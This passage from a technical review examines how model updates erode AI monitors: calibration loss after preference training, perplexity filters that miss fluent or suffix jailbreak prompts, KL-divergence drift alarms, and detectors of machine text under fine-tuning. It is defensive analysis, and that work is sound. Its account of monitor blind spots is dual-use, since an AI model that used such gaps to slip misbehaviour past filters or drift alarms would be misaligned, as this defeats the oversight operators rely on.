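OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented how RL from human feedback affected the model's calibration. Developers have mostly not published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Operators therefore have to measure calibration themselves or rely on studies of open models.

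Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested four fine-tuned models on 2,000 questions from three collections covering general knowledge, medicine and elementary science. Three were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Their calibration errors across all four models ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%. Xiao and colleagues attribute these errors to preference collapse, in which training on pairs makes the model favour the better answer more strongly than people do. By their account, the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

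These figures probably overstate the typical harm, because Xiao and colleagues picked models with notably poor calibration. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was "decent" in their tests. That model is the clearest case of post-training doing little harm, but another result casts doubt on it. *DiCal* (2026) reports a calibration error of 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. The two results need not conflict, because the questions and prompts differed, but they show that whether a model appears well calibrated depends on the test.

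RL on problems with checkable answers may cause overconfidence too. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after such training and grouped them by final answer. Answers became less varied at every level of difficulty, and on questions the base model almost never solved, the trained model often settled on a wrong answer. The experiment didn't measure calibration error, but a model that repeats one wrong answer assigns it too much probability.

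In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers per question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and tested whether greater variation predicted mistakes.

| Model and sampling | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, one wording | 0.875 | 0.778 |
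| Chat, one wording | 0.792 | 0.681 |
| Base, six wordings | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| Chat, six wordings | 0.836 | 0.731 |

The chat model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes less well than the base model's did. Its confidences separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly, and rescaling them all cannot repair that. Spreading the 12 samples over six wordings of the question closed about half the gap between the models but barely helped the base model, so part of the chat model's problem was that its certainty depended on the wording.

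### Repairing the confidence

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a model. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer is most probable. Operators choose T to minimise the calibration error on questions with known answers.

Suppose that in the 100-question example, every question in the most confident group had answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 lowers 0.95 to 0.72, close to the group's 70% accuracy. But if the other two groups had probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10), the same temperature would lower their confidences to 0.48 and 0.37, well below their accuracy. The total error would fall from 15.5% to 7.2%.

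Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. They also tested both methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not used for fitting.

| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
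| – on ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| – on ARC-Challenge | 8.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| – on ARC-Challenge | 13.3% | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| – on ARC-Challenge | 13.2% | 9.9% | 4.2% |

Fine-tuning had lower error than temperature scaling on all four models when the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. On ARC-Challenge, each method did better on two models. For Olmo 2, the temperature that more than halved the error on the original collections hardly reduced it on ARC-Challenge. A temperature can therefore stop working well when the questions change, as can a monitor's threshold.

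The errors in the table concern only the chosen answer. On a second measure, which checks the probabilities of all the options, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning on every model when the collections were the same. This matters for monitors because they often use the probabilities of tokens the model would not have chosen. Calibration-aware fine-tuning also changes the deployed model, so it adds to the drift from any older reference.

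Both repairs need questions with known answers. Because the base model is often better calibrated than its tuned version, an operator can instead choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. This works poorly when the two models' top answers differ. The base model's confidence in answer B doesn't show how often the tuned model is right about answer C, and matching the two sets the temperature too high and makes the tuned model underconfident.

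*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) therefore proposes DACA, which uses only the questions on which the models agree. The base model can come from a different family. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base, DACA cut GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. *DiCal* reports that DACA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error on MMLU from 10.8% to 7.8%, while *DiCal*'s own method lowered it to 2.9%. *SupportCal* (2026) gives each disagreement its own weight, arguing that discarding them all is too crude. All these methods rely on the base model being well calibrated on the questions at hand, which an operator cannot check without labelled answers.

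### Which monitors this affects

Calibration matters most to monitors that use the deployed model's own probabilities, such as self-scoring prompt filters, membership inference, and contamination detectors based on that model's loss. Researchers have measured calibration mainly on multiple-choice answers, so the errors above do not translate directly into false alarms. But similar overconfidence in ordinary text would predictably distort a monitor's scores.

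Suppose one token follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it the other 30%. A calibrated model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while an overconfident one might give them 0.95 and 0.05.

| | Calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the common token follows | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Loss if the rare token follows | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Average loss | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0.39 | 1.35 |

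The text is the same in both columns, but the average loss is 0.32 nats higher under the overconfident model and the spread is about three and a half times as wide. A self-scoring filter with an old threshold would flag more harmless prompts, especially those with unusual wording. A membership test could wrongly classify a text made up of common tokens as training data because its loss is low.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's. An operator who scores a text in the user's turn before an update and in the model's turn afterward could mistake this difference for drift.

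A monitor with an outside scorer avoids these problems when it scores prompts. If it scores outputs, the deployed model's overconfidence can still affect the result indirectly, because an overconfident model more often picks the tokens it rates most probable.

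## What happens to perplexity filters and KL-based alarms?

After an update, a perplexity filter can miss attacks it used to catch, and a KL-based alarm can flag nearly every harmless response. No published study appears to have run either monitor on the same traffic before and after an update, so the evidence comes from calculations and comparisons between models.

### Building a perplexity filter

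A designer first chooses whether the deployed model or an outside model will be the scorer. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of guardrails for language models, used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as its scorer.

The second choice is whether to average over the whole prompt or over short windows. A 200-token prompt might contain 180 tokens of ordinary text with a loss of 3 nats each and 20 tokens of gibberish with a loss of 9 nats each. The whole prompt then averages 3.6 nats, an unremarkable perplexity of 37. A ten-token window inside the gibberish averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100.

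A filter that scores prompts in windows raises more false alarms on long prompts, because each window is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless window independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, a filter that cuts prompts into ten-token windows flags 2% of harmless 200-token prompts and 18% of harmless 2,000-token prompts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates individual tokens instead of windows, taking their neighbours into account.

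The last step is to set the threshold. A designer who wants a false positive rate of 1% can score 1,000 harmless prompts and use the tenth-highest score, though sampling error leaves the true rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Wang and colleagues instead followed Jain and colleagues in using the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Such a threshold depends on a single unusual prompt, and the designer still has to measure how many harmless prompts exceed it.

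### False positives in 2023 and since

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to score about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These were mostly short messages, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. One-word messages such as "ok" had no perplexity, since GPT-2 had no earlier token to predict them from.

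The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2%. A classifier that also used the prompt's length scored 94.2%, because the attacks were long and the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were short.

Jain and colleagues measured false positives on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions.

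| Deployed model, scoring its own prompts | Flagged, whole prompt | Flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The filters caught at least 99% of prompts with an adversarial suffix, but Jain and colleagues considered this false-alarm rate untenable if the operator drops every flagged prompt.

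Later evaluations found far fewer false alarms. The perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 guardrail configurations that Wang and colleagues ranked. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested a perplexity filter in a similar setup and reports that the filter flagged 0.6% of AlpacaEval prompts. The filter flagged none of the 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, 164 coding tasks or 150 mathematics problems.

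Technical text may still cause trouble despite that result. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. The mathematics problems in the *SelfGrader* test are word problems in plain English, and the coding tasks are short functions with written descriptions. Both are probably easier to predict than a server log or a page of formulas.

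The filter also caught less. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it stopped 38% of the suffix attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an average of 95.8% of hostile prompts passed across nine kinds of attack. Fluent hostile prompts generally pass such filters. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) confirmed this in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where 3,000 checks at five thresholds raised no alarm.

### When an outside model scores the prompts

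*SelfGrader* tested the perplexity filter with four different models. This is the closest available substitute for testing the filter before and after an owner replaces the deployed model.

| Deployed model | Harmless prompts flagged | Success of 1,000 fixed hostile prompts | Suffix attacks caught | Success of suffix attacks, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.16% | 7.8% | 38% | 13%, 10% |
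| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.15% | 25.7% | 38% | 13%, 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.15% | 0% | 38% | 0%, 0% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 0.16% | 47.4% | 96% | 89%, 3% |

The false positive rate is the same for all four models apart from rounding, as expected when an outside model does the scoring. The filter also let all 1,000 fixed hostile prompts through for every model, though those prompts almost never worked on one model and worked nearly half the time on another. An operator who moved from Qwen3.5-9B to a model as vulnerable as Vicuna would see no change on the filter's dashboard. Pratap and colleagues found a similar range with no defence in place, where the same 100 prompts succeeded on 0% to 56% of attempts, depending on the model.

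Replacing the model can also change how conspicuous suffix attacks are, because attackers adapt the suffixes to the model. The filter nearly eliminated these attacks for Vicuna but hardly helped Llama-3. Three of the four detection rates are identical, so those tests may have shared prompts, although *SelfGrader* describes the suffixes as optimised for each model. The contrast with Vicuna therefore counts as one comparison rather than three.

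Harmless traffic can change too, because an update that makes a model better at a task attracts people who need it. Suppose a filter flags 0.5% of ordinary prose and 8% of prompts containing code. If an update makes the model a better programmer and the share of code prompts rises from 5% to 40%, the overall false positive rate rises from 0.9% to 3.5%, even though each prompt's score stays the same.

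### When the deployed model scores the prompts

Jain and colleagues' results give some idea of how much an update could affect filters that use the deployed model's own probabilities. Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA, but the whole-prompt filter using Vicuna flagged 11.1% of a set of harmless instructions, while the one using Guanaco flagged 5.7% of the same set. Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold by applying the same rule to its own model. Resetting the threshold with the same rule after an update therefore may not restore the old false positive rate, and keeping the old threshold gives even less assurance.

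Monitors are likely to degrade most in specialist domains, because fine-tuning changes the loss most there. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold of 5 nats using general prompts, then fine-tunes its model on clinical notes, which lowers the loss on clinical text by 1 nat and raises it on general text by 0.3. The attack is a clinical prompt in which a fifth of the tokens are gibberish, and the loss on those tokens is 9 nats both before and after fine-tuning. The loss within each group of prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats.

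| Prompts | Average loss before | Flagged before | Average loss after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, general | 3.5 | 0.1% | 3.8 | 0.8% |
| Harmless, clinical | 4.5 | 16% | 3.5 | 0.1% |
| Attack, clinical | 5.4 | 79% | 4.6 | 21% |

After the update, the filter stops rejecting doctors' questions, but it also misses most attacks, because the clinical words around the gibberish now pull the average below the threshold. However, the gap between harmless and hostile clinical prompts has grown from 0.9 to 1.1 nats, so a new threshold for clinical prompts would catch more attacks than before at the same false positive rate.

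Updates can also raise the loss on users' text. Fine-tuning software often computes the loss only on the answers, so training doesn't directly preserve the probabilities the model assigns to users' words. If those probabilities fall, harmless prompts begin to set off the filter.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

A KL-based alarm checks the deployed model's output. For each generated token, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the deployed model's, then adds up the differences over the response. A high total may point to tampering or to a habit the model picked up in training. (JailGuard, a guardrail that Wang and colleagues list, also uses KL divergence, but it compares responses with one another.)

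The exact divergence between two language models is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares ways to estimate it. The plain method samples texts from the deployed model and averages their total log-probability ratios between the deployed and reference models. Its estimates are right on average but noisy, and they can be negative even though the true divergence cannot.

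The two-token example from earlier shows why. The deployed model has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference has 0.7 and 0.3, and the divergence is 0.116 nats. A token sampled from the deployed model contributes +0.25 nats nine times in ten and −1.10 nats otherwise. The per-token standard deviation is 0.41 nats, about three and a half times the divergence the alarm is meant to measure.

A better method computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of the sampled text and adds up the results. In the example, every position contributes exactly 0.116. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimator is also right on average, never has a higher variance than the plain one and is never negative. It takes little extra time, but it needs both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and an API typically returns probabilities for only the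 most likely tokens.

The estimators were tested on a GPT-2 model that had been trained to write film reviews and then preference-trained to make them positive. Its divergence from the version before preference training averaged 6.76 nats per response. With one response to each of 512 prompts, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats and the exact-step estimate 0.11. An alarm that judges one response at a time does not average over prompts, so its standard deviation would be about 23 times as large (the square root of 512), or roughly 3.6 nats with the plain estimate and 2.5 with the exact-step estimate.

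A third estimator, common in RL software, adds a correction that prevents negative estimates. In the same test it gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The correction includes the ratio of the reference model's probability to the deployed model's. This ratio becomes enormous when a text is likely under the reference model but fine-tuning has made it very unlikely under the deployed model. Copying this formula from a training library into an alarm therefore risks sudden extreme scores.

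Sampling settings can also distort the score. If the two-token model generates at a temperature of 0.5 while the monitor still uses probabilities computed at temperature 1, the average score doubles from 0.116 to 0.235 nats, even though the weights haven't changed.

### A legitimate update and a fixed alarm

Suppose the deployed model starts as a copy of the reference, so every response scores zero, and the operator sets the alarm at 5 nats. A legitimate update then adds 0.05 nats per token, so a 200-token response scores 10 nats, twice the alarm level.

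Individual responses' scores vary around this average. For two similar models, the variance of a token's score is about twice the divergence, here 0.1. If tokens are independent and the total scores roughly follow a normal curve, the average total grows in proportion to the response's length, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the length.

| Response length in tokens | Average score | Standard deviation | Flagged at 5 nats | Flagged after subtracting 0.05 per token |
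|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 3.2 | 50% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 10 | 4.5 | 87% | 13% |
| 400 | 20 | 6.3 | 99% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | over 99.9% | 31% |

With the exact-step estimator, which scatters less, the alarm would flag an even larger share of the 200-token responses.

Real updates vary widely in how far they move the model. The GRPO run on Qwen3-8B described earlier, at under 0.004 nats per token, would add less than 0.8 nats over 200 tokens, barely affecting the alarm. The preference-trained GPT-2 model would add more than 5 nats on an average response. Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned small models with SFT on answers from a larger model, which moved them by 9 to 61 nats per response on general knowledge and instruction following. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, so their figures indicate only the scale.

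Dividing the score by the number of tokens stops the average from growing with response length, but one threshold still doesn't fit all lengths. At a threshold of 0.1 nats per token, the updated model would set off the alarm on 13% of 50-token responses and 1.3% of 200-token ones.

### What subtracting the new normal level hides

The obvious fix is to measure the average score of accepted responses after the update and subtract it from each score. This removes most of the false alarms but leaves many on long responses (see the table's last column), because the spread of scores has also grown. The alarm threshold must account for both the average and the spread. For a false positive rate of 1% at 200 tokens, it must be 10 nats plus 2.33 standard deviations, or 20.4 nats.

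This restores the false positive rate but makes the alarm less sensitive. Before the update, misbehaviour that added 8 nats to a response's score would on average have exceeded the alarm level by 3 nats. The same misbehaviour now brings the average score to 18 nats, which is below the new level. If the scatter stays the same, the alarm catches only about 30% of such responses.

Subtraction also hides any undesirable behaviour the update introduced. If an unwanted habit accounts for 0.01 of the 0.05 nats per token, subtraction treats that habit as normal. The alarm can detect later departures from the updated model's usual behaviour, but it can't show whether that behaviour was acceptable.

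A single average can be wrong for every kind of response, too. Suppose 70% of responses are code, with a divergence of 0.02 nats per token, and 30% are clinical answers, with 0.12. The overall average is still 0.05. At 200 tokens, the alarm level of 20.4 nats would flag about 70% of harmless clinical answers and almost no harmless code. A misbehaving code response would need about 16 nats more than usual to reach that level, so the alarm would miss faults in the code. The operator would spend most of the time reviewing sound clinical answers.

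## Can a fixed reference model still recognise text from a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning the generating model on human writing can make a fixed reference model much worse at telling machine text from human text. Dawkins and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 tweets lowered the AUROC of the detector Binoculars from 0.86 to 0.64 when its reference models stayed the same. Some of the loss from such fine-tuning comes from the mismatch between the reference and generating models, which a better reference model could fix. The rest comes from the text becoming more like human writing. The effect of ordinary new model releases ranges from severe to negligible, depending on the version and the kind of text.

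### From token probabilities to a score

A text's plain log-probability is a poor guide to who wrote it, because it depends heavily on the topic. When GPT-4 answered a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, a Falcon reference model gave the passage a perplexity well above its average for human writing. The detector doesn't see the request that would explain the odd combination of words. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. Binoculars and an earlier detector, Fast-DetectGPT, address it by comparing the text's log-probability with the value expected in the same context.

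Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compute

score = (ln q(text) − μ) / σ

where q is the reference model. At each position, the method keeps the preceding text as it is and considers the other tokens that could have come next. μ is the average total log-probability of texts made up of such alternatives, and σ is the standard deviation of that total. One model can propose the alternatives while another scores them. If a single model does both, −μ is the total entropy of its predictions, so the numerator is the text's log-probability plus that entropy. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, machine text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0.

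In the earlier two-token example, if the reference model assigns the two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, then μ is −61.1 nats and σ is 3.9 nats over 100 tokens.

| Generating model | Loss per token under the reference | Average score over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.441 | 4.4 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.780 | −4.4 |

Text can score high even if the model that generated it differs from the reference model. Text drawn from the reference model's full distribution scores zero on average, and the score rises only if the generating model favours probable tokens more strongly than the reference does. Generation software often leaves out improbable tokens, which has the same effect. Fine-tuning that concentrates probability on fewer tokens, as RL often does, could make a model's output easier to detect, while training on varied human writing could make it harder.

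Binoculars divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. It uses two versions of the open model Falcon, the base model Falcon-7B and the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B-Instruct. If b and c are their next-token probabilities, the score is

Binoculars score = loss of the text under c / cross-entropy

cross-entropy = −(1/n) × Σ over positions [Σ over the vocabulary b(token) × ln c(token)]

The original paper is ambiguous about which model has which role, so this arrangement follows the running code as *CrisisFake* (2026) describes it. The cross-entropy is the expected loss under the instruct model if the base model chose each next token. Suppose it is 3.0 nats for a passage. If the passage's actual loss is 2.4, its score is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. If a person instead wrote less predictable words with a loss of 3.0, the score would be 1.0. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901. The capybara passage scored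 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it despite its high perplexity.

Neither detector needs access to the model that wrote the text. Hans and colleagues caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, using only the Falcon pair. They suggest that this works because modern language models have nearly the same architecture and were trained largely on the same web pages. In the early tests of Fast-DetectGPT, a mismatched reference also made detection only slightly worse. For GPT-2 and three other open models of that period, the average AUROC was 0.987 when each model scored its own text and 0.960 when a different model, GPT-Neo, scored all of it. With GPT-Neo as the scorer, the AUROC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. All of these models were tested as their developers released them, without further fine-tuning.

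### Before and after training on tweets

Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on text from four chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) before and after fine-tuning the models on 800 or 2,000 tweets. Each model wrote posts with the same topics and opinions as a collection of real tweets, and the detectors had to distinguish the model's posts from the real ones.

The AUROCs below compare the original models with the versions trained on 2,000 tweets. The detectors' reference models stayed the same, so the comparison directly measures reference drift.

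| Generating model | Binoculars, before | Binoculars, after | Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2, before | Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.803 | 0.577 | 0.851 | 0.555 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.857 | 0.637 | 0.855 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.822 | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.495 | 0.631 | 0.507 |

After fine-tuning, most of the detection results are close to guessing. On sets with equal numbers of human and machine posts, Binoculars at its default threshold classified 73.7% of posts correctly when the original Llama-3-8B had written the machine posts, and 56.5% when the fine-tuned version had. Choosing a new threshold on labelled posts from the fine-tuned model raised the accuracy to only 60.8%. The decline therefore came mainly from greater overlap between the scores of human and machine posts. A uniform shift in the scores, which a new threshold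 could have corrected, explains little of it.

The detectors were less useful before fine-tuning than their AUROCs suggest. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught only 3.5% of the original Llama-3-8B's posts, so it was already failing at that threshold before the model was fine-tuned. The posts were probably too short, since Hans and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both found that their detectors improve as texts get longer.

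### How much of the loss comes from the reference?

One can separate the two causes of the decline by giving the detector the best possible reference, the fine-tuned model itself. Dawkins and colleagues did this for the Llama models, and also tried two other references: the original model and a "sister", the same original model fine-tuned on the other number of tweets. The table gives Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for each combination.

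| Generating model | Scored by itself | Scored by the original model | Scored by the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 0.879 | 0.879 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 800 tweets | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 tweets | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.750 | 0.750 | – |
| Llama-3-8B, 800 tweets | 0.810 | 0.722 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 tweets | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.672 |

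Fine-tuning the deployed copy of Llama-3.2-1B on 2,000 tweets lowers the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.702 when the original model is the reference. Using the fine-tuned model itself as the reference raises it to 0.772, so the mismatch accounts for 0.070 of the 0.177 loss. The other 0.107 remains even with a matched reference, which suggests that the text itself has become harder to tell from human writing. After training on 800 tweets, the mismatch accounts for more of the loss (0.095) than the change in the text does (0.064).

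This split is only approximate, because AUROC differences don't strictly add up and the two self-scored results come from different scorers. It can be misleading, as in the 8B results, where AUROC is higher when the fine-tuned models score their own text than when the original model scores its own. Taken alone, that would mean fine-tuning made the text easier to detect and the mismatch caused the entire loss.

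Other detectors contradict this reading. When each model scored its own posts by plain log-probability, the AUROC fell from 0.978 for the original Llama-3-8B to 0.710 for the version trained on 2,000 tweets. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each model's own posts fell from 99.2% to 80.3%. The original model's posts were therefore easy to recognise, but Fast-DetectGPT did worse on them when the model scored its own posts (AUROC 0.750) than when the much older GPT-2 scored them (0.855). The formula may explain this. A chat model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens writes predictable text, but Fast-DetectGPT scores that text relative to the model's own low entropy, which removes much of the signal.

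Plain log-probability gives a more consistent picture across both model sizes.

| Generating model | Original model scored by itself | Fine-tuned model scored by itself | Fine-tuned model scored by the original | Share of loss that a matched reference leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 800 tweets | 0.964 | 0.758 | 0.643 | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2,000 tweets | 0.964 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 62% |
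| Llama-3-8B, 800 tweets | 0.978 | 0.760 | 0.663 | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, 2,000 tweets | 0.978 | 0.710 | 0.610 | 73% |

By this measure, roughly two-thirds of the loss comes from the text. Replacing the outdated reference with the exact deployed model would recover about 0.1 of AUROC, which would help but leave most of the loss. At a false positive rate of 1%, the log-probability detector with a matched scorer caught 52% of posts from the original Llama-3-8B but only 9% of posts from the version trained on 2,000 tweets.

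Human readers also found the fine-tuned text harder to recognise. In an online study with 250 participants, people correctly classified 61.2% of posts when the machine posts came from the original GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the version trained on 2,000 tweets. Since people don't use a reference model, a mismatch between the reference and deployed models can't explain that decline.

### Can a related model stand in for the exact one?

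An operator who can't obtain the exact fine-tuned model might have the original or a similar fine-tuned version. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that the original is a better scoring model than any similar fine-tuned version for both sizes of Llama, and that this also holds for their other detectors, but their tables only partly support this conclusion.

With Fast-DetectGPT, the original beats the sister in three of the four cases. The exception is Llama-3-8B trained on 800 tweets, where the sister has an AUROC of 0.738 and the original 0.722. That gap may be chance, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01 if the test used the posts left over after training, about 1,100 from each group. But the sister is ahead in all four cases when the score is plain log-probability, by 0.015 to 0.024, and also when the score is the average logarithm of each token's rank.

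Whether the original or a sister works better therefore seems to depend on the detector, and the choice makes little difference outside Fast-DetectGPT. The exact model has a clearer advantage, beating the better of the two substitutes by at least 0.07 in every case with both Fast-DetectGPT and log-probability.

A monitor's reference model may therefore not be good enough, even if it was fine-tuned on similar data and shares its starting point and training method with the deployed model. The results are weaker evidence about using an older snapshot of the deployed model, which may be closer to it than a sister model fine-tuned separately from the same original. Methods such as DALD and kNNProxy instead adapt the reference to the generating model's new outputs.

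All of these comparisons use short English posts from X about eleven controversial topics, and each result comes from a single run. The generating models are all from the Llama and GPT families. Only the Llama models could score their own text, because OpenAI's models are closed, so nobody can divide the loss for GPT-4o in the same way. The fine-tuning also aimed to make models write like people on social media. Training a model to write code or solve mathematics problems might not make its text more human-like, so the detectors might lose less.

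### New versions from the same developer

For most operators, the deployed model changes when its developer releases a new version. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 detectors on 29 versions from seven model families, with five kinds of text ranging from news to social media posts. The steepest drop they highlight for Fast-DetectGPT was between two releases of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, from an AUROC of 0.91 on the March 2024 version to 0.65 on the October 2024 version.

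EvoBench also includes fine-tuned and pruned descendants of Llama 2 (pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller). Fast-DetectGPT and several simpler likelihood detectors did better on text from these models when the scorer was Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama 2. Yu and colleagues argue that pruning preserves the features that a model's descendants share. But Sheared-LLaMA also descends from Llama 2, so its similarity to the generating models might explain some of the gain.

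A decline of this kind can be hard for an operator to notice. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, treat human writing as roughly stable while machine writing keeps changing. If so, a detector with a fixed reference keeps its old false positive rate, and only the number of missed machine texts grows. Their own detector, which combines a trained classifier, a likelihood score and measures of style, had an AUROC of 0.978 on a test set that included text from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although its training texts came only from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The likelihood score typically had a weight of about 0.3, so the result doesn't show how well that score would have done alone.

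The most recent comparison, Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), covers 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites by every version. They were also only modestly better than chance at ranking machine text above human text. Both detectors did badly even on the oldest versions, so they were unsuited to the task from the start and the results are not evidence of drift.

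Nakajima and Mizuno did find drift in classifiers they trained themselves, which don't use a reference model's probabilities. Classifiers trained on a developer's earlier versions caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 later versions, out of 20 tested. They caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor. Across all pairs of versions, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one version did on the other (rank correlation −0.85).

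The time between model releases was a much less reliable guide. A classifier trained only on Qwen2.5 still detected 86% of the rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained only on GPT-4 detected at most 0.6% of those by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Nobody appears to have tested at this scale whether likelihood detectors behave similarly. If they do, an operator would learn more by comparing samples of the old and new models' writing than by checking how long ago the model was last updated.

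### Where a fixed reference still works

Fixed references can still work very well on longer, conventional prose from unmodified models. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, tested both detectors on text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Kind of text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
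|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Creative writing | 0.956 | 0.998 |
| Scientific papers | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Program code | 0.663 | 0.700 |

The difference in detection between essays and code is larger than most of the losses from fine-tuning above, so a change in what people use the deployed model for can hurt a detector as much as a change in the model. For similar reasons, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that a detector's result should be used only as a reference, not as decisive evidence.

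A detector can also score highly on a benchmark by picking up differences in formatting rather than wording. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific text. They found that human abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, often kept their original line breaks, while machine abstracts came as a single block. On those collections, a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly without using any of the words.

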